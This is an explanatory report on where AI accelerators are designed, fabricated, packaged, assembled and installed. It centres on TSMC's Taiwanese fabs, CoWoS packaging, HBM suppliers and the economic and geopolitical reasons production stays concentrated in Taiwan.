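# The geography of AI chip fabrication, packaging and data centres

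## How an AI chip is made, packaged and installed

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors that carry out the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the US company Nvidia. Google designs tensor processing units (TPUs), Amazon designs Trainium, and the Chinese company Huawei designs Ascend. Engineers in the United States design a typical accelerator, a plant in Taiwan prints its circuits, South Korean factories supply most of its memory, and another plant in Taiwan joins the pieces. Assemblers in Taiwan or Mexico then build it into a server, which most often goes to a data centre in the United States. Firms build fabs (chip-making plants) close to suppliers and skilled engineers, but choose data centre sites mainly for their access to electricity.

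### From design to finished wafer

Designers decide how to arrange a chip's computing units and its connections to memory, and they check the layout in simulation. They then send the fab a set of files, which mask makers use to produce masks, the plates that carry the pattern of each layer. A new generation takes years to design. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) names Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, all US companies, as the main designers. Broadcom works with Google on the TPU. Nvidia accounted for 65.5% and Google for about 22% of the computing capacity that five large designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.

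Fabrication begins with a blank wafer, a polished disc of silicon 12 inches (300 mm) across. Machines coat it with a light-sensitive film, project the pattern of one layer onto the film, and wash away the parts the light has changed. Other machines then etch the uncovered material or deposit new material in the gaps. The fab repeats this cycle for dozens of layers, until the transistors and the wiring above them are complete.

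The projection step, lithography, largely determines how small the features can be, because shorter wavelengths of light print finer lines. Fabs print most layers with deep-ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 193 nm in the most advanced deep-ultraviolet machines. For the finest layers of a leading-edge chip, they use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nm. A laser produces EUV light by striking droplets of molten tin. Air and glass absorb this light, so the process runs in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses.

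ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of EUV machines. Its customers have installed them in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and elsewhere. Because there is no other supplier, the Dutch government can use export licensing to decide which countries obtain them.

The largest of those customers is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips designed by other companies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, assumes that TSMC has about 90% of world capacity at 5 nm and below, with a range of 85% to 95%. Epoch takes this figure from industry analysts, who may also be counting the older 7 nm generation. A leading-edge wafer typically spends three months or more in the fab, and a 3 nm wafer sells for about $20,000. Testing the dies on the wafer and then sawing them apart takes another one to four weeks. One wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator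 dies.

### Memory and packaging

Logic dies can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply them with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces this problem by sitting right beside them. Its makers thin memory dies, stack eight, twelve or more of them, and connect the layers with vertical wires through the silicon. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply nearly all of it. The two Korean firms held roughly four-fifths of the market or more in early 2026. The memory has to be ready before packaging starts, about eight weeks before the finished accelerator is sold.

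Advanced packaging joins the logic to the memory. A lithography machine can print an area of only about 26 by 33 mm in one exposure, so designers split the logic of the largest accelerators between two or more dies. In TSMC's process, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), the logic dies and memory stacks sit on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring. TSMC or a partner then bonds the interposer to a substrate, the base that connects the package to a circuit board. Virtually all high-end accelerators use CoWoS. Packaging, final assembly and testing together take about eight weeks, and a failure during these steps can mean scrapping every die and memory stack in the package.

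According to Epoch AI, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025 (the HBM by value), but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. Much of the remaining logic production goes to processors for phones and computers. Epoch concludes that memory and packaging were the main limits on accelerator output that year. A fab could in principle have switched wafers from phone chips to AI chips, but the extra dies would have had to wait to be packaged.

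Epoch's timings are not fully consistent. Its methodology has the wafer finished 10 weeks before the accelerator is sold, while its analysis of 2025 has the dies fabricated 16 weeks before. The 10-week figure fits the stages better, since testing and cutting take one to four weeks and packaging takes eight, for a total of nine to twelve weeks.

### Servers and data centres

Server makers mount the accelerators on boards with ordinary processors, network equipment, power supplies and cooling. A common Nvidia server holds eight GPUs, while the newer NVL72 system fills a rack with 72. Some makers, such as Dell and Supermicro, sell under their own brands, while others, such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wiwynn, build to order. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that this stage is much harder to trace than earlier ones because it involves so many components and countries.

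Trade figures only partly show where servers are assembled. Taiwan supplied 36% of US server imports in the first half of 2026 and Mexico 34.5%, according to a bank study cited in Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. China's share of US computer equipment purchases has fallen from 60.4% in 2017 to 2%. Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub* lists Foxconn, Flex, Jabil and Sanmina among the companies with assembly lines in Mexico.

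These shares probably overstate how much of the work has left Taiwan. Mexico's imports from Taiwan rose 146.4% in the year to 30 June 2026, and S&P Global (2026) finds that computer servers led the increase. US customs may therefore record some servers as Mexican even though workers in Taiwan largely built them.

At the data centre, technicians connect the racks to power, cooling and the network and test them as a single cluster. Epoch AI puts the delay between delivery and operation at weeks or months. Chip companies often record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, so server assembly adds to the delay between sale and operation. It is reasonable to assume that assembly and installation together take three months. Adding three months in the fab and ten weeks of testing and packaging gives a total of about eight months. An accelerator that began operating in October 2026 would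 therefore have been a blank wafer around February, if it spent no time in storage.

Most accelerators are installed in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page gives an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records and Chinese production data, that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ended up there and about 10% in China. The US share of all data centres is lower, at roughly half according to Carpinelli and colleagues.

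| Stage | Main firms | Main places | Latest share, with date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google with Broadcom, AMD, Amazon | United States | Nvidia: 65.5% of capacity shipped by five designers, Q4 2025 (Voronoi) |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands | ASML: 100%, 2026 |
| Wafer fabrication, 5 nm and below | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | TSMC: about 90% of capacity, 2025 (Epoch AI) |
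| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung: roughly four-fifths or more, early 2026 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE | Taiwan | CoWoS: virtually all high-end accelerators, 2025 (Epoch AI) |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wiwynn, Dell, Supermicro | Taiwan, Mexico, United States | US server imports: Taiwan 36%, Mexico 34.5%, first half of 2026 (Mexico News Daily) |
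| Installation | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States | United States: 72% of capacity added since 2022, October 2026 (Epoch AI) |

### Units of measurement

Companies state the capacity of fabs and packaging plants in **wafers per month**, meaning the number a plant can process, which may be more than it ships. Epoch estimates that TSMC produced about 400,000 wafers at 3 nm in the last quarter of 2025, or about 133,000 a month. Adding logic wafers to CoWoS wafers makes no sense because they are different objects.

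Data centres are usually measured by **IT power**, the electricity available to the computing equipment, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). It is easily confused with the rated power of the chips alone, which is lower because it leaves out the rest of the server, and with the power of the whole facility, which is higher because it includes cooling and losses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* documentation puts facility power at roughly twice the rated power of the chips.

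The **H100-equivalent** (H100e) is a unit for adding up the computing power of different chips. The H100 is the Nvidia GPU that was most common in 2023 and 2024. Epoch divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

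This comparison uses specifications on paper and ignores memory and the links between chips, which can matter a great deal. For example, Epoch estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown only 2.6 times.

As a rule of thumb, 10,000 H100e need about 10 MW of IT power. Actual H100s need more. At 1,500 watts per chip, the illustrative figure in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 10,000 of them would need 15 MW. Newer chips need less power per H100e because they do more arithmetic per watt. Among the five largest sites on Epoch AI's list in late 2026, the ratio ranges from 8.1 MW per 10,000 H100e at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, to 12.7 MW at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which uses Amazon's own chips. Estimates of computing capacity based on megawatts alone can therefore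 be off by about a quarter in either direction.

### The world's stock and its owners

The world had 20.2 million H100e on 31 March 2026, according to a June 2026 data insight by Ben Cottier for Epoch AI. By the rule of thumb, that capacity needs around 20 GW. The 20.2 million figure most likely refers to installed chips. Epoch AI had estimated that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 and, assuming installation lags sales by a quarter, that 16 million were in operation. On the same assumption, the 20 million would have been running by the end of March 2026. All these totals are uncertain, and the 90% intervals on Epoch's sales estimates typically span a factor of two.

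These figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI calculates that the capacity chip companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. They added 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If growth continued at the same pace, they sold about 13 million more in the first half of 2026, and the installed stock was about 33 million at the end of September. This extrapolation could be several million off. Still, TPU shipments alone reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second.

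Epoch AI estimates that five "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of this capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The rest belongs to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Chinese companies, and many other businesses and research centres. Projects that Nvidia labels "sovereign AI", which governments support to gain their own computing capacity, made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of those chips too.

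Companies often use AI chips that they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch's ownership figures assign those chips to the cloud companies that rent them out. At New Carlisle, Anthropic uses chips that Amazon owns. Ownership can also be unclear, because outside investors sometimes hold part of a data centre through a joint venture.

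The owner's nationality also doesn't show where a chip is located. US hyperscalers commonly build abroad, and Chinese companies can rent capacity from foreign clouds. A Chinese customer may train its models on a chip in Malaysia that a US company owns, so tables of chips by owner, location and user would each list that chip under a different country. The 71% that five US companies own and the 72% that ended up in the United States are different sets of chips, because some of the five companies' chips are overseas and many chips in the United States have other owners.

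### Concentration by firm and by place

Concentration at every stage of production can be measured by firm or by place. Concentration by firm is the share of an activity that the largest companies control, and concentration by place is the share located in the largest production sites, whoever owns them. The two often occur together, as in Taiwan, but one can change without the other. When TSMC opens a fab in Arizona, production becomes less concentrated by place but not by firm. When TSMC passes packaging work to ASE, another Taiwanese company, packaging becomes less concentrated by firm but the work stays in Taiwan.

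Geographic concentration exposes all the plants in an area to the same earthquake, blockade or power cut, regardless of who owns them. When one firm dominates, its strategic mistakes and price increases affect its customers wherever its plants are. Governments can regulate companies headquartered on their territory, including much of what those companies do abroad, and they can also regulate buildings within their borders. The Dutch government, for example, licenses ASML's exports of EUV lithography machines, but it cannot send an inspector into a fab in Taiwan to see how TSMC uses them.

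## Taiwan: why most AI chips are fabricated on one island

Most of TSMC's fabs, and most of the world's leading-edge capacity, are in Hsinchu, Taichung, Tainan and Kaohsiung, four cities on Taiwan's west coast. Economists have two standard explanations for why an industry stays in one place. Alfred Marshall pointed to what firms gain from having the right neighbours, and Paul Krugman to the cost of building a second plant. Both help explain why the fabs remain in Taiwan, but neither explains well why they began there.

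### TSMC's fabs by science park

TSMC builds its large fabs in phases. Each phase is in effect a separate plant, so a single fab can make several generations of chips. In 2025 the company ran four very large fabs, which it calls gigafabs: Fab 12 in Hsinchu, Fab 15 in Taichung, and Fabs 14 and 18 in Tainan. TSMC puts their combined capacity at more than 13 million wafers a year.

Tainan matters most for the AI chips on sale in 2026. TSMC's Fab 18 there has four phases at 5 nm and four at 3 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs use a refined version of the 5 nm process, and its Rubin GPUs use 3 nm. TSMC is converting some of the 5 nm lines to 3 nm, which is fairly cheap because 85% to 90% of the machines can be reused.

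TSMC began volume production on its next-generation 2 nm process in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung in 2025. Tom's Hardware expects 2 nm capacity to reach around 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. This is inferred from press reports that 3 nm capacity reached 60,000 wafers a month in its first year, and from TSMC's statement that 2 nm capacity will start out 45% higher.

The table below combines the mid-2026 list in Tom's Hardware with three press reports: TrendForce (2026) for the later Hsinchu phases, an earlier TrendForce article for the Taichung start date, and Circuits Assembly's *TSMC accelerates fab construction with up to 10 facilities targeted for 2026* for the later Kaohsiung phases. A16 and A14 are TSMC's names for the processes that follow 2 nm, nominally 1.6 nm and 1.4 nm.

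| City | Fab and phases | Process | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu | Fab 20, phases 1–2 | 2 nm, A16 | Increasing production |
| Hsinchu | Fab 20, phases 3–4 | Below 2 nm | Civil works under way in February |
| Taichung | Fab 25, phase 1 | A14 and its successors | Under construction, production due in the second half of 2028 |
| Tainan | Fab 18, eight phases | 5 nm, 3 nm | Volume production |
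| Kaohsiung | Fab 22, phase 1 | 2 nm, A16 | Increasing production |
| Kaohsiung | Fab 22, phases 2–3 | 2 nm, A16 | Equipped, production due to rise in the second half |
| Kaohsiung | Fab 22, phases 4–5 | 2 nm | Under construction, due to operate by late 2027 |

More than 90% of TSMC's capacity and 87% of its staff are in Taiwan, according to *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report* gives a slightly newer staff figure of 86.1% (78,787 of 91,487 people), which includes VisEra, a Taiwanese subsidiary.

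The 90% figure for Taiwan's share of TSMC's capacity is harder to check. TSMC reports total capacity of more than 17 million wafers in 2025, so the four gigafabs account for roughly three-quarters. Five smaller Taiwanese fabs and the new 2 nm plants add to that, which makes 90% plausible. That figure covers chips of every generation, and Taiwan's share of TSMC's leading-edge capacity was probably higher, because in 2025 the company had only one fab abroad, in Arizona, that made chips at 5 nm or below.

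### How the state started the cluster

In the early 1970s, foreign electronics companies assembled products in Taiwan, but the island made few chips. The government founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) in 1973 to change this. Three years later, ITRI licensed an ageing chip-making process from the US company RCA and sent engineers to RCA's plants for training. ITRI opened a demonstration fab in 1977, and within months its yield was higher than RCA's.

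ITRI then turned its research into companies. In 1980 it spun off United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), and the government opened Hsinchu Science Park close to ITRI and two technical universities. In 1985 the government recruited Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, to run ITRI. He founded TSMC in 1987 with staff and a fab from the institute. Intel and Texas Instruments declined to invest. The government provided about 48% of the capital, the Dutch company Philips about 28%, and Taiwanese investors the rest, some only after ministers pressed them.

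TSMC's business model was also unusual. It made only its customers' designs and promised never to compete with them, while most chip companies at the time made their own designs in their own fabs. Engineers in California could therefore start chip companies without building fabs, as Nvidia's founders did in 1993, and design could stay in the United States while fabrication grew in Taiwan.

### Marshall: suppliers, engineers and knowledge

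The English economist Alfred Marshall asked in *Principles of Economics* (1890) why a trade such as cutlery could stay in one town for generations. He found three advantages for firms near one another. Specialised suppliers have enough customers to set up nearby, skilled workers and employers find each other easily, and knowledge spreads between firms. Economists call these advantages **agglomeration economies**.

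Patel and colleagues count at least 189 semiconductor companies in Hsinchu Science Park, including 95 chip designers, 17 contract chipmakers and 17 testing and packaging firms. The park produces around 60% of Taiwan's semiconductor output by value. Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, said in 2025 that the company could get anything it needed within an hour.

Speed is valuable because an idle fab is expensive. TrendForce cites a press estimate that a new 2 nm fab costs NT$300 billion (about $9.6 billion). If TSMC writes that off over five years, the fab costs around $220,000 an hour whether or not it is running. A supplier's engineer who can reach a broken pump the same morning instead of the next day saves TSMC a lot of money.

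Hou's one-hour claim can't apply to everything, because EUV machines come from the Netherlands and Japanese companies make much of the world's silicon wafers and light-sensitive film. It fits chemicals, parts and repairs better. TSMC reports that most of its chemical suppliers have put their new operations near its main fabs, and that most makers of wafer-polishing materials have moved closer or plan to. These suppliers followed the fabs, so their presence gives TSMC a reason to stay in Taiwan but doesn't explain why it started there.

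**Engineers.** TSMC has set up 57 semiconductor programmes at 17 Taiwanese universities, according to Patel and colleagues. In 2025 it offered jobs to 413 of the 1,028 interns at its Taiwanese fabs and VisEra. A new engineer with a master's degree earned more than NT$2 million (about $64,000) that year, including bonuses and profit sharing. When a new process runs into trouble, TSMC can temporarily move thousands of engineers between sites, which is practical because no two of its Taiwanese fabs are more than three hours apart by car.

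In Marshall's account, workers also benefit because they can change employers without moving house. This seems less important at TSMC, where only 2.9% of staff left in 2025. The local labour market benefits TSMC mainly by providing a steady supply of graduates.

Marshall wrote that in an industrial town the secrets of the trade are "in the air". TSMC and the Taiwanese government work hard to stop chipmaking secrets from spreading this way. Since 2022, taking core technology for a foreign power has carried a prison sentence of up to 12 years, and in August 2025 prosecutors charged three former TSMC employees over 2 nm secrets.

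Knowledge spreads much more freely inside the company. Fab 20 is next to TSMC's global research centre, so researchers can quickly see whether a process works in production. Tom's Hardware describes a control system that gives all the gigafabs the same recipes and machine settings. When engineers fix a defect in one phase, they can apply the fix in the others. TSMC says it transferred the 2 nm process 20% faster than the 3 nm process because researchers and fab staff worked more closely together.

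Strictly speaking, these are advantages of a large firm, not of a cluster. Engineers can also send settings and data overseas. Only the work that needs people in the same building ties the fabs to Taiwan, and there are no public figures on how much of that work there is.

WaferTech, a fab that TSMC set up in Washington State in 1996, gives a rough idea of what the three advantages are worth together. TSMC needed four years to get operations there under control, and even then the profit margin on identical products was 20% to 25% lower than in Taiwan, Patel and colleagues report. Poor coordination with headquarters added to the costs, so the lack of a local cluster explains only part of the gap.

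### Krugman: one plant or two

Krugman, a US economist, begins *Geography and Trade* (1991) with a manufacturer that has customers in two regions. A single plant can supply both, but the firm then pays to ship goods to the distant region. A second plant would save this freight. Let F be the fixed cost of the second plant, x total demand, s the share of demand in the distant region, and t the cost of shipping one unit there. The firm builds one plant if

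F > t · s · x

In Krugman's example, two regions demand 10 units in total, each plant has a fixed cost of 4, and shipping a unit between regions costs 1. The firm builds one plant if the distant region buys 3 units, because shipping them costs less than a second plant, but it builds two if each region buys 5. The split in demand depends on where factories are, because factory workers buy goods too. A region with an early lead in manufacturing has more customers, which attracts more factories. It can keep the lead even if the other region would have been just as suitable.

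The rule can be applied to a fab that makes only AI chips, with round numbers:

- **F** is $9.6 billion, the press estimate for a 2 nm fab. Over five years that is $1.9 billion a year.
- **x** is 3 million accelerators a year. This takes about 20,000 wafers a month, if each wafer yields 25 usable dies and each accelerator needs two.
- **s** is 72%, Epoch AI's estimate of the US share of AI computing capacity added since 2022.
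- **t** is $20, assuming that a packed accelerator weighs 2 kg and air freight costs $10 per kg.

Freight then costs 20 × 0.72 × 3 million, or about $43 million a year. The second fab costs roughly 45 times as much. Shipping an accelerator would have to cost nearly $900 before two plants made sense, so one plant is still cheaper even if the assumed weight and freight rate are both much too low.

This calculation exaggerates the case for staying in Taiwan, because TSMC has to pay for many fabs wherever it builds them. It built or converted about nine phases a year in 2025 and 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and it can build a phase in Arizona instead of one in Kaohsiung. Staying in Taiwan therefore saves only the extra cost of running a distant site, such as training new staff and duplicating suppliers. That extra cost would still outweigh the freight if it exceeded $43 million a year,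 less than half a percent of the price of the fab.

In the model, firms also build near their largest market, which for AI chips is the United States. If the plant were there and all other customers were in Asia, the share of accelerators crossing the Pacific would fall from 72% to 28%. TSMC would save about $26 million a year, far too little to justify moving a fab. Because freight is cheap, the location of customers hardly matters, and the advantages Marshall described can determine where the fabs go.

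### Luck, policy and path dependence

Neither model explains why the fabs are in Taiwan in particular. Samsung makes leading-edge chips south of Seoul, and Intel does so in Oregon, Arizona and Ireland. Both companies have kept suppliers and skilled engineers around their fabs for decades. Having all the fabs close together is useful but not essential, since Intel's sites are thousands of kilometres apart and for years it copied each new process exactly from one site to the next.

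Taiwan's share of world production depends heavily on the record of one company, TSMC, and Marshall's advantages also do not explain why TSMC did better than its neighbour UMC. UMC is seven years older, has its headquarters in the same park and hires from the same universities, but it gave up developing leading-edge processes in 2018. Around the same time, TSMC overtook Intel, whose 10 nm process was about three years late. If Intel had kept to its schedule, many AI chips might now come from Oregon and Arizona.

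Government support wasn't enough either. In 1987, the year TSMC was founded, a state-owned group in Singapore helped found Chartered Semiconductor, which also became a contract chipmaker. Chartered never caught up with TSMC, and an Abu Dhabi state investor bought it in 2009.

Policy is still the best explanation for why Taiwan has a chip industry. ITRI paid for the first fab and trained the first engineers, and private investors were reluctant even in 1987. Good management helped TSMC rise, as did luck, since Chang happened to be available and Intel later stumbled. Path dependence, the way early events narrow later choices, explains more with every new fab, because TSMC can staff and supply a plant in Kaohsiung from what it already has in Tainan, and no other country can offer that. The government still helps by setting time limits for some permits, and Patel and colleagues find that permitting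 in Taiwan takes about half as long as in the United States.

### Earthquakes, energy and blockade

Earthquakes are frequent in Taiwan, but they have so far cost TSMC little. Net of insurance, the company lost about NT$3 billion after the April 2024 earthquake and NT$5.3 billion after the January 2025 earthquakes. Each loss was less than 0.2% of that year's revenue. Newer fabs have anchored machines and seismic isolation, which limit the damage.

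A stronger earthquake close to Tainan would be much more serious. The largest of the January 2025 earthquakes struck in the county next to Tainan. TSMC makes 2 nm chips in two cities, and Tom's Hardware notes that an earthquake or power failure at one would probably spare the other. The 5 nm and 3 nm processes, which most current AI chips use, have less protection because much of their capacity is at Fab 18 in Tainan.

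All the sites share a weakness in their power supply. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy and closed its last nuclear reactor in May 2025. Gas provides nearly half of its electricity and arrives by ship as liquefied natural gas. In 2025 the island could store enough for only about 11 days. TSMC reports that power cuts and voltage dips have interrupted production at times. It says drought could do the same, and has expanded its water recycling in response.

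China could exploit this dependence on shipping by blockading Taiwan. It claims the island as its territory, and in December 2025 its military practised blockading the main ports. Chips could still leave by air if planes could fly. At 2 kg each, 3 million accelerators weigh 6,000 tonnes, or about 60 loads of a large cargo aircraft. Fuel can't come in that way. The government could reserve electricity for the fabs, and coal stocks last longer than gas stocks, so the fabs wouldn't necessarily close after 11 days. But a wafer takes months to finish, and a fab needs a constant supply of imported chemicals and spare parts.

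If Taiwan's chip exports stopped completely, data centres abroad could keep installing chips for about three months, because server makers would already be assembling those chips into servers. After that, new capacity would depend on the much smaller output of fabs elsewhere. Patel and colleagues cite a White House estimate that the 2021 chip shortage cost the United States about $240 billion, or 1% of its GDP. That shortage lasted for months and mostly affected older chip types. Losing Taiwan's fabs in a war would cost far more, since replacing them would take years.

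An invader would probably not gain a working chip industry. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, argued in 2022 that nobody could run the fabs by force, because they rely on constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, software and equipment. Some Taiwanese politicians call the industry a "silicon shield" that deters an attack, because China would also suffer from the loss of chips. That deterrent has probably weakened, because US export controls already deny Chinese companies most of the best AI chips, so they have less to lose. China still buys many older chips from Taiwan, but its leaders may decide about war on political grounds, regardless of the damage to industry.

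### Taiwan's limits on moving new processes abroad

Building fabs in other countries would reduce these risks, but many Taiwanese fear it would also give the United States less reason to defend the island. The government therefore restricts how soon TSMC can use its newest processes abroad. Companies need official approval for large overseas investments, and a 2025 amendment to the Industrial Innovation Act allows the government to refuse it on national security grounds.

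In late 2025, officials at Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council described an "N-2" test, under which a process that TSMC uses abroad must be at least two generations behind its newest one in Taiwan. The earlier standard required a gap of one generation.

How strict this rule is depends on how officials count generations. TSMC plans to start making 3 nm chips in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027. Those chips will be two generations behind if A16 is in production by then and counts as its own generation, but only one behind if A16 counts as a version of 2 nm, as Tom's Hardware describes it.

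The same ambiguity affects the 2 nm fabs that TSMC plans to open in Arizona. The first way of counting would allow 2 nm production to move abroad once A14 production starts in Taiwan in 2028, while the second would delay the move until the generation after A14. Officials could also allow earlier moves by counting processes that are still in development. If they count only processes in production, TSMC will make 2 nm chips only in Taiwan for at least three years after their introduction in 2025.

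## Packaging and memory: why chips made in Arizona return to Taiwan

TSMC makes some of Nvidia's Blackwell dies near Phoenix, Arizona, but flies them to Taiwan for packaging because all its CoWoS packaging lines are there. A blockade of Taiwan would hold up accelerators with Arizona dies almost as surely as those with dies from Tainan. Amkor, a US packaging company, plans to start packaging chips in Arizona in early 2028, and TSMC intends to follow before 2029. The memory in the package comes mostly from South Korea. SK Hynix expects to package memory in Indiana from the third quarter of 2029, a year later than it first announced.

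### From Phoenix to Taiwan and back

Nvidia and TSMC produced their first Blackwell wafer in Phoenix in October 2025, and the fab has since moved to volume production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. In July 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reported that the fab had made its first dies for the GB300, a newer Blackwell product, and that these were also going to Taiwan.

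The wafers travel about 7,000 miles (11,000 km) from Arizona to Taiwan, where TSMC saws them into dies and joins each pair of dies to eight stacks of memory. The finished GPU then goes to a server assembler. Foxconn in Houston and Wistron in Fort Worth, Texas, are setting up plants that will build GPUs packaged in Taiwan into trays and racks, so a die made in Phoenix can cross the Pacific twice on its way to a data centre in Texas.

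The detour costs very little in freight. A wafer weighs about 125 grams, and a box of 25 weighs perhaps 8 kg with its carrier. The box holds enough dies for about 300 accelerators and costs $80 to fly to Taiwan at $10 per kg, so the outward trip adds around 25 cents to each accelerator. The return flight costs about $20 for a 2 kg accelerator, the same as flying one made entirely in Taiwan.

Tariffs could be a much larger cost. UDN's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用*, a Taiwanese press report from April 2026, puts the US tariff on chips returning from Taiwan at 15% or more, although exemptions may reduce what importers pay.

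### How CoWoS joins the parts

CoWoS packaging starts with the interposer, the wiring layer beneath the dies and memory. In CoWoS-S, the original version, the interposer is a single piece of silicon. Large ones exceed the area a lithography machine can print at once, so the fab has to stitch several exposures together. Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges sit inside a layer of resin and copper wiring, so that only the densest connections need silicon. Each interposer has to match one processor's arrangement of dies, memory and power supply.

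Technicians test the logic dies on their wafer, then saw out those that work. Bonding machines place the logic dies and memory stacks on a wafer of interposers and connect them through thousands of tiny solder bumps. This step is the "chip on wafer" part of the name. Resin fills the gaps and holds everything in place, and a saw cuts the wafer into separate modules.

In the "on substrate" step, machines mount each module on an organic substrate, which spreads the module's fine connections far enough apart for a circuit board. Most of these substrates come from Japan and Taiwan. The package then gets a lid and goes through electrical tests. Testing has also become a bottleneck. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, the previous generation, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price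 increase*.

A fault costs far more once the parts are bonded, because separating them is uneconomical. Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 and yields 25 usable dies, and each package combines two dies with eight memory stacks that cost $3,000 in total. Rejecting a faulty die before bonding loses about $800. Finding the same fault after bonding loses both dies and all the memory, or about $4,600.

TSMC keeps such losses low. Its CoWoS yield is above 98%, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026). A Blackwell package has two dies and eight memory stacks. If faults in these ten main parts are independent and equally likely, a 98% yield requires each part to be free of faults 99.8% of the time. At the costs above, scrap then adds about $90 to the cost of each good package. At a new plant with a 90% yield, it would add about $510, and a million packages would cost $420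 million more than at TSMC.

High yields will be harder to maintain as packages grow. TSMC already produces packages around five times the size of a single exposure. For 2028, it plans one 14 times the size of a single exposure, with up to 20 memory stacks, according to 周's *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*. With four logic dies and 20 stacks, a 99.8% success rate for each part would mean that only about 95% of packages work.

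Package size also limits output. About ten packages the size of 5.5 exposures fit on a round 300 mm wafer, but only about three the size of 14 exposures do, with a lot of waste around the edge. TSMC is therefore developing a process that uses large rectangular panels instead of wafers.

### The packaging plants and their customers

TSMC's packaging plants, like its fabs, are along Taiwan's west coast, in Hsinchu, Taoyuan, Zhunan, Taichung, Chiayi and Tainan. The Chiayi site is new, and one of the Tainan plants is a former display factory that TSMC bought in 2024. TSMC plans to build 13 more plants in Taiwan over the next few years, including both fabs and packaging plants, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*, a report on its October 2026 earnings call.

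| Company | Main sites for AI packaging | Work |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Hsinchu, Taoyuan, Zhunan, Taichung, Chiayi and Tainan, Taiwan | CoWoS and other advanced packaging |
| ASE and its subsidiary SPIL | Kaohsiung, Taichung and Changhua, Taiwan | CoWoS work that TSMC passes on, and similar processes of their own |
| Amkor | Incheon and Gwangju, South Korea; Peoria, Arizona, under construction | Packages similar to CoWoS, and testing |
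| Intel | Rio Rancho, New Mexico; Penang, Malaysia | EMIB and Foveros, Intel's own processes |

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. Epoch AI uses industry estimates for the end of each year up to 2025. For 2026 and 2027, Tom's Hardware cites an estimate from TrendForce, and Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* cites one from Taiwan's China Times. TrendForce's estimate is the lower of the two for 2026 and the higher for 2027.

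| Date | CoWoS capacity, wafers per month |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | over 106,000 or over 130,000 |
| 2027, planned | 227,000 or over 200,000 |

The two 2026 figures differ by about a fifth. One may be an average for the year and the other a year-end figure, but neither report gives a definition. On either estimate, TSMC will have expanded its CoWoS capacity more than sixfold in the three years to the end of 2026.

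Nvidia is the largest customer. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that Nvidia and Apple had most of TSMC's advanced wafer and packaging capacity, and that Amazon was getting more 3 nm wafers. Apple mainly uses InFO, a TSMC packaging process for phone chips, rather than CoWoS, so Nvidia's share of CoWoS is probably much larger than Apple's.

Nvidia has also paid to reserve capacity elsewhere. In July 2026 it agreed to pay Amkor $1.5 billion in advance for packaging and testing in Arizona (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*). A $1.3 billion agreement for South Korea followed in October, and Amkor puts the total at $3 billion, presumably rounded up. In November Amkor began building an extension in Gwangju for AI packaging (Evertiq, 2026, *Amkor breaks ground on new building in South Korea*).

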